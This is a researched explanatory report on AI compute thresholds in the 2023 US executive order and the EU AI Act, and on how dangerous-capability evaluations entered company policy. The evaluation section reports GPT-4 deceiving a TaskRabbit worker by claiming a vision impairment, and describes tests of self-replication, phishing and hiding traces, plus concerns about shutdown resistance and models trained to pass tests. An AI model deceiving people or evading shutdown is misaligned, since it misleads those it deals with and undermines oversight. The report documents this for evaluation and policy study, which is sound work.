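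Anderljung and colleagues had already used the 10^26 figure in July, in an appendix on how a law might define the models it covers. They liked compute thresholds because these are simple and predictable, and because a developer who can pay for that much compute can probably afford to comply. They noted that 10^26 was perhaps more than anyone had yet used and would cost close to $100 million or more. They also suggested exempting developers below that figure, so that small and academic developers could be certain the rules did not apply to them. But they made no definite recommendation, and they pointed out that better algorithms would make models below any fixed threshold steadily more capable. To address this, they suggested, among other options, a threshold that falls over time according to a formula. The order instead left updates to the threshold to the Commerce Department.

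On 19 September, six weeks before the order, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked at the White House, gave the same number to another Senate subcommittee. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) describes 10^26 as "several times larger than any AI system made before". A Biden official gave a similar reason at a briefing before the order's release, saying that the threshold would miss current models but probably catch the next generation, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended.

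These accounts agree about the aim, but none explains why the drafters chose 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25, and no drafter seems to have published an explanation. They may have chosen it only because it is a round number a little above the compute used to train the largest models of the time.

The 10^26 threshold most likely reached the order through RAND. A letter from Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order, which he linked to government censorship, and he exaggerated in saying that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models, and wanted unsafe models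 held back until their developers fixed them, but the order included neither measure. He had also proposed 10^26 as the threshold for a duty to keep models secure, whereas the order only required companies to describe their security.

No general model is known to have crossed the threshold by the time Biden signed the order. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of the threshold. With training compute doubling every six months, developers would close that gap in about 14 months. In September 2024, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, no publicly available model exceeded 10^26 operations, although some companies had probably started building one. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, after the order had been revoked, was above the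 threshold. The Commerce Department did not publish the reports it received, so outsiders cannot tell what it learned about models still in training.

### What the thresholds mean in chips, days and dollars

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching the US threshold and the EU's lower one. He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and trains with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can then perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and at 40 per cent efficiency it achieves 8 × 10^14, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour. Dividing each threshold by that hourly figure gives the number of chip-hours needed. Clark added 50 per cent to the cost for bugs, hardware faults and other mishaps. The table uses his assumptions, but the rows for days leave out that allowance.

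| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 3.5 million | 34.7 million |
| Days on 10,000 chips | 14 | 145 |
| Days on 100,000 chips | 1.4 | 14 |
| Rental cost | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| Cost with allowance for mishaps | $10.4 million | $104 million |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An H100 is only half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so a developer using that format would pay about $210 million to reach 10^26. Clark estimated $119 million for the older A100 chip, assuming a price of 80 cents an hour and an optimistic 60 per cent efficiency, with no allowance for mishaps. All these figures cover only the computing for one training run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments.

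A fixed compute threshold costs less to reach whenever chip performance rises faster than rental prices. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so at the same efficiency it needs 15.4 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. If it rents for $4.50 an hour, the run costs $69 million, the same as on H100s. At $3 an hour, the run costs $46 million, or $69 million with the allowance.

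The biological threshold was too low to serve as a spending threshold. On Clark's assumptions, 10^23 operations cost about $104,000, including the allowance, and take two weeks on 100 chips. Many university laboratories could pay for that, so the argument that only rich companies would bear the burden did not apply to biological models.

### The proposed reporting rule and the export rule

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. That September the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months, and then to answer the department's questions. The proposal kept the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised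 the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It set no separate threshold for biological models.

The proposed rule also settled an ambiguity in the order by specifying speeds without *sparsity*, a technique that skips some calculations and that developers seldom use in training. Reaching 10^20 operations per second without sparsity takes about 50,000 H100s, compared with about 25,000 at Nvidia's published top speed, which assumes sparsity. The department expected that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

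The reporting rule was never finished. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Order 14148 cancelled a long list of Biden's orders and made no finding about compute thresholds.

By then the threshold was also in an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January, in the last week of Biden's term. Most of it concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for companies based in the US and 18 allies. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption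 did part of what Anderljung and colleagues had wanted from an adjustable threshold, because the rule would cover fewer models as open models improved.

The export rule would have had a much stronger legal effect than the 2023 order, which required companies above the threshold to report information. Under the rule, they would have needed permission to send their own products abroad. Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation.

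### Why the number outlived the order

State legislators began copying the order's 10^26 threshold while the order was still in force. California's legislature used it in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and later state laws used it too. The federal figure probably appealed to legislators partly because they did not have to defend a new one and the largest developers had already had to measure their training runs against it.

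Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the 2024 bill, defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that developers had already tested the public models below the threshold for highly hazardous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested this exemption, which is easier to defend than a claim that models become dangerous at 10^26. But it assumes that future models below the threshold will be as harmless as the ones already tested, which becomes less likely as algorithms improve.

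Critics objected to the threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, who was one of the 24 authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. But the critics had not agreed on a replacement. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops had considered test scores, financial cost, energy use and the number of users as additional criteria, and found none of them perfect. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told ABC News that the count of operations was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Hammond, who favoured a compute threshold over rules on how people use AI, called it "the light-touch approach", according to *Reactions to the Executive Order*.

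In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari argues that the order set an important precedent by showing that officials can administer compute-based reporting duties. That assessment is generous, because the order lasted less than 15 months and never had a final rule. Ansari also points out that the US and EU thresholds both rely on developers' own figures. Toner and Fist had warned that this matters more as the duties get heavier. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large transactions into smaller ones. A developer facing strict rules would have a similar reason to count its compute in a way that keeps it below the threshold.

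According to Just Security, Trump's 2026 order has the National Security Agency set the threshold for a covered model, using a classified test of what the model can do in a cyberattack. The order does not return to the 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations.

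## The EU AI Act and its threshold for systemic risk

The European Union also chose a compute threshold, but it put the threshold in a statute and imposed duties beyond reporting. The EU AI Act has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. If training such a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a tenth of the US figure, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The first draft of the law contained none of these rules because it was meant to regulate the uses of AI, not the models.

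### How models got into a law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by *intended purpose*, the use a company designs a system for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Chatbot providers would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and most other systems would face no new requirements.

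A large language model has no single intended purpose. GPT-3, then less than a year old, could write advertisements or sort job applications, and its developer could not know in advance what each customer would do with it. The proposal would have put most duties on a company that built, for example, a hiring tool on top of the model. That company could not inspect the training data or retrain the model, while the developer, which could do both, would have had no clear duties. The proposal also did little about dangers not tied to a particular use, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

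The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, tried to fit general-purpose systems into the existing scheme. Its text of December 2022 applied the high-risk requirements to any such system that might be put to a high-risk use, once the Commission had decided how to adapt them. A developer could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed on the text.

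The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for developers of what it called *foundation models*, whatever the models' purpose. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and register their models in an EU database. Parliament set no minimum size, so a start-up with a small model would have had the same duties as OpenAI with GPT-4.

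That autumn, negotiators worked on a compromise that would place the heavier duties on only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in a joint paper in November that the risk lay in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, at first without penalties. Their argument was a fair defence of the 2021 design, but the three governments also had industries to protect. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's few developers of large models, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules for models.

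The deal of December 2023 created two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only developers of models with systemic risk would also have to look for dangers and reduce them. The 10^25 threshold probably made this easier to accept. The Commission said at the time that it captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and the models that Mistral had published were far below it. The three governments also got a version of their codes, since the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show compliance.

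### How the Act classifies a model

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It treats compute as evidence, not as the legal test, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

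Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, gives the lawmakers' reasons for the threshold. It describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 as an "initial threshold", but does not explain how they chose that number. Unlike the US figure, the EU threshold was just low enough to cover the best models already on sale.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. A developer can therefore give notice before it has trained the model. The notice must include the compute to two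 significant figures and an explanation of the estimate. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists seven things for it to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
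- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold is a proxy for the harm that a popular model with a serious flaw could do to many people at once, even if it were not especially capable. Systemic risk in the Act is broader than catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists discrimination and disinformation at scale as examples, alongside weapons development and loss of control.

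Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document the results. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The article does not specify particular tests or a score that a model must achieve, so others had to supply most of the detail.

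### What a presumption does that a cutoff does not

The EU's presumption is *rebuttable*, so the compute threshold mainly determines who must produce the evidence, whereas a fixed cutoff would determine whether a model comes under the rule. A developer whose model is above the threshold must convince the Commission that it falls short of the most advanced models, while the Commission must make the case for designating a model below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds*, written while the Act was awaiting final adoption, pointed to the word "presumed" as a sign that compute would not be the sole determinant of risk.

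A company might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs poorly because its training data was poor. To seek an exemption from the duties, it can send benchmark results with its notification, or forecasts if the model is not finished. The European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the amount of data and the tools that the model will use, so even a failed request gives officials information about the model. The company remains subject to the duties while the Commission decides. If the request succeeds, the company must return to the Commission when the facts change substantially.

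A developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of complying with Article 55. The 2023 US order took the same position, which is sensible because otherwise a developer that had good safeguards could escape the duty to maintain them.

The standard for a successful rebuttal is relative. "High-impact capabilities" means capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will rise over time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 might therefore be unremarkable two years later, and the developer of a similar new model could argue against its classification as a systemic-risk model. This partly corrects for an outdated compute threshold. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen does not lose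 that ability when a competitor releases something better, and the harm it could do depends on the defences people have, not on how it compares with other models.

The Commission can change the number through a *delegated act*, secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission says it could also add other thresholds. Under Article 51, the number should reflect the state of the art, and reasons to adjust it include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* objects to the hardware reason because a more efficient chip makes 10^25 operations cheaper without making the resulting model more capable.

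Even the first reason could justify moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it over time, an option Anderljung and colleagues raised in 2023. But the best models use ever more compute, so a threshold meant to single them out should rise. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

### What the 2025 guidelines count

The Act defines a general-purpose model in words ("significant generality", "a wide range of distinct tasks") that a small developer would struggle to apply. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the models below 10^23 in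 its sample came from academic and non-profit researchers and were not the kind it wanted to cover.

This too is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if trained with 10^24 operations, and neither is one that only plays chess. The guidelines do not bind developers or the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

They also settle some questions about what counts as training compute. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it then discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the new one learned. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent, a much tighter margin than OpenAI's factor of two or three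 in 2018. Even so, a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25 and so crossed the threshold.

The guidelines then deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose that a developer publishes a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took

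6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The model is general-purpose, because it generates text and is well above 10^23, but it is below 10^25 and so escapes the presumption of systemic risk. A third of its compute is 2.1 × 10^24. The consequences for a second company that trains the model further depend on how much text it uses:

| Extra training | Compute used | Share of original | Result for the second company |
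|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^21 | 0.13% | Not a provider of the model |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40% | Provider of a general-purpose model, with duties limited to the modification |
| 10 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^24 | 67% | Provider of a model with presumed systemic risk |

In the last case the total is 1.05 × 10^25, because the guidelines count the compute used to train any existing weights a developer builds on. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the second company meets the one-third rule if it uses a third as much text as the first, here 5 trillion tokens. Few companies use that much to modify a model, and the European Commission says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

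If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it must use a third of 10^23 instead, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. In the example, if the first developer kept its figure secret, the limit would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, or about 80 billion tokens.

The rule measures how much training a modifier does, but even a little training can greatly affect a model's safety. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and that the EU threshold also ignores the compute a model uses when it runs. A company in the first row of the table could remove all of a model's refusals and still not count as its provider.

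### How the Code of Practice defines the work

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies most of the detail that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, as Paul, Weiss record in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and a third, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk.

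The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks their own models might pose. For each risk, the developer follows roughly the same steps. It describes in a *safety framework* how it will assess the risk and what level it will accept. It defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and tests the model to see which tier it has reached. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

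For cyberattacks, a developer might define a tier as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. It would test the model on realistic networks, allow a margin for abilities that the tests missed, and decide what protection the model needs if it comes close to that tier. The Code requires the developer to document all this and usually to use outside evaluators, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Carey, whom Ansari cites, objects that the Act leaves private companies to define the risks it regulates. The Code narrows this freedom by naming four risks, but it sets no common limit for any of them.

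Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Other developers must explain how their own measures satisfy the law and can expect more requests for information. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The large Chinese developers were not on the list either.

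### Who is covered, and what the Commission has done

The threshold covered perhaps two models when the negotiators agreed on it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed exceeded 10^25 operations, and the number is surely higher now. These counts are estimates because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. On Jack Clark's 2024 assumptions, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, so the EU threshold no longer applies only to a few very rich companies.

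The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

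The AI Office has started with the mildest of these powers, requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. The questions covered copyright as well as safety, so the recipients probably included developers whose models are below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their AI agents, although lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

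On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Two months later, several civil-society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders, urging them to follow up the requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

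### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the articles on systemic risk, from the 10^25 presumption to the duties in Article 55, or the fines for model developers. But it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by formally approving it. The stated reason is that codes have limited legal effect and developers can rely on one without formal approval.

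The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI *systems*, the products that companies build from models. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate. These inspection powers cover a chatbot as a product, but the Office must use its separate powers of August 2026 for the model inside it.

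In the largest change, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, because technical standards were late. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules on models, which three governments had wanted to replace with codes of conduct, are already in force.

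## How tests for dangerous capabilities entered company policy and law

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them but does not name any specific tests. The tests developers use grew out of work in early 2023, when OpenAI let a small non-profit check whether GPT-4 could keep itself running on the internet without human help. By May 2024, sixteen companies had promised governments to test for dangerous abilities and act on the results. Parts of that promise are now law, although the companies still largely decide which results count as dangerous.

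### What ARC Evals asked of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to ARC Evals. ARC Evals was then a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later became the independent organisation METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power and set up copies of itself. Anyone trying to shut down a model with those abilities would have to find every copy.

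GPT-4 could only produce text, so ARC connected it to a program that carried out its commands, returned the results and let it delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves.

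ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for these tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. The report says a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

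The tests are best known for a lie that GPT-4 told. *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC's own account, gives the transcript. The opening instructions told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and that it should hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. A researcher clicked and typed in the browser as the model directed. When a CAPTCHA blocked the new account, the model planned to delegate the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, so the researcher replaced that step with a hint that the hired worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

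The worker solved one CAPTCHA and then asked whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. It then sent a second CAPTCHA, which the worker also solved, but it had expired by the time the model went to enter the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

The published transcript contains no instruction to lie, so the episode is fair evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone when a task seemed to call for it, though poor evidence that it could act alone. OpenAI's summary left out the hint and the expired CAPTCHA. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story and stresses how much of it the researchers had engineered. ARC had allowed such help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. It had stopped by the time of its first full report,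 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues' *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), in which people stepped in only when a model refused a task.

Developers soon ran similar tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model scored 0 per cent on replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the smaller steps.

### Ability and inclination

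Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned experiments like these into a general scheme. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

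They separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it tends to do. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyberattacks, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. An alignment evaluation might test whether a model resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. The CAPTCHA episode is evidence about both, because the model was able to make up a plausible excuse and chose to do so.

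Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This cautious assumption lets developers start with capabilities, which are easier to test. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but showing that it is safe to trust requires confidence about how it would behave in a wide range of situations. For example, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down reveals little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

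Failure on a capability test is harder to interpret than success, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted testers to use methods such as fine-tuning, which ARC had been unable to use on GPT-4.

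They wanted developers to test smaller models before a large training run, then repeat the tests during training, before release and after it. Developers should delay or stop the work if the results were worrying enough. They also warned that developers might train models to pass the tests, and compared this with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They advised governments to set up formal reporting of results, require outside audits and write such evaluations into AI regulation.

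### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario. For biological weapons, which eleven of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) cover, the developer might imagine a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to produce a known virus and asks a model for instructions and help when experiments fail. A test built around a novice provides little evidence about what the same model could do for a government weapons programme.

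The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of help at which it would need stronger safeguards. The policies that METR compared in December 2025 set it in different places:

| Policy | Who receives the help | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic technical background | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
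| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft (High) | Experts, or people with a science education | Meaningful help with a novel threat for experts, or a known one for the others |
| Magic | Non-experts | Ability to make a viable pandemic agent |

A model could cross OpenAI's threshold and still be well below Magic's. Developers also have to decide for themselves how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

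Testers can't ethically ask a volunteer to make a weapon, so they use substitute tasks. The cheapest are exam questions about virology and laboratory methods. Testers can also have experts grade long answers, or compare how well people plan an experiment with and without the model. A trial in a real laboratory is closest to the scenario but takes months. Whatever the task, testers should draw out the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools and preventing it from refusing. Only seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to this.

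The testers then compare the score with the threshold. An easy test mainly helps rule out danger, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to be much help to a novice. If the model passes, the developer knows only that it needs a harder test. Anthropic (2026) described this "zone of ambiguity" when it announced a new version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high.

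Crossing the threshold triggers the safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for relevant models in May 2025. The company says it also applies the safeguards when it is unsure whether a model has passed a threshold.

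### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A threshold like OpenAI's depends on *uplift*, the difference a model makes compared with what people could do without it. OpenAI's outside testers had made a rough attempt to measure this in 2023 by researching questions about weapons with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. They found that the model sometimes saved several hours. But research is only part of making a virus, and someone with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

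In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised controlled trial to test whether LLMs help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

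Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

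Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, but this difference was not quite significant either. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models were less useful for assembling DNA because they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

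This result does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that they calculated the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

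None of the thresholds in the table specifies a multiple, so a developer could cite a figure of 1.4 to support either decision. The trial also left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and users with more practice might have got more out of the models. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over the design.

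The trial ended in August 2025, and its findings were also old by the time the paper came out the following February. Anthropic, which had supported an extensive laboratory trial, complained that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Quick tests no longer produce clear results about biology, and the better ones take too long to inform a decision about the model being tested.

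### From voluntary promises to company frameworks

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised internal and external testing, including for biological and cyber risks, before releasing any model more powerful than those already available. The commitments did not specify which test results should stop a release.

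Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first attempt by a company to state in advance how it would respond to dangerous capabilities in its models. It used if-then commitments, an idea METR had introduced that year. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards, and if those safeguards were not ready, it would wait. The company said this required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy defined the first levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until Anthropic knew more about what such models could do.

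OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework the next May. By the end of 2025, nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

One objection is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and profits from the release. Shevlane and colleagues thought that nothing could replace internal testing, because a company's own researchers know the model best and have the fullest access to it. That is a good reason for them to run tests, but not for them alone to decide what counts as a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares the practice to companies "checking their own homework" and notes its poor record in other industries.

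### The summits and the state institutes

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments began to build their own capacity to test AI models. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Neither institute could legally require developers to provide access to their models, so both depended on agreements with them.

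At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

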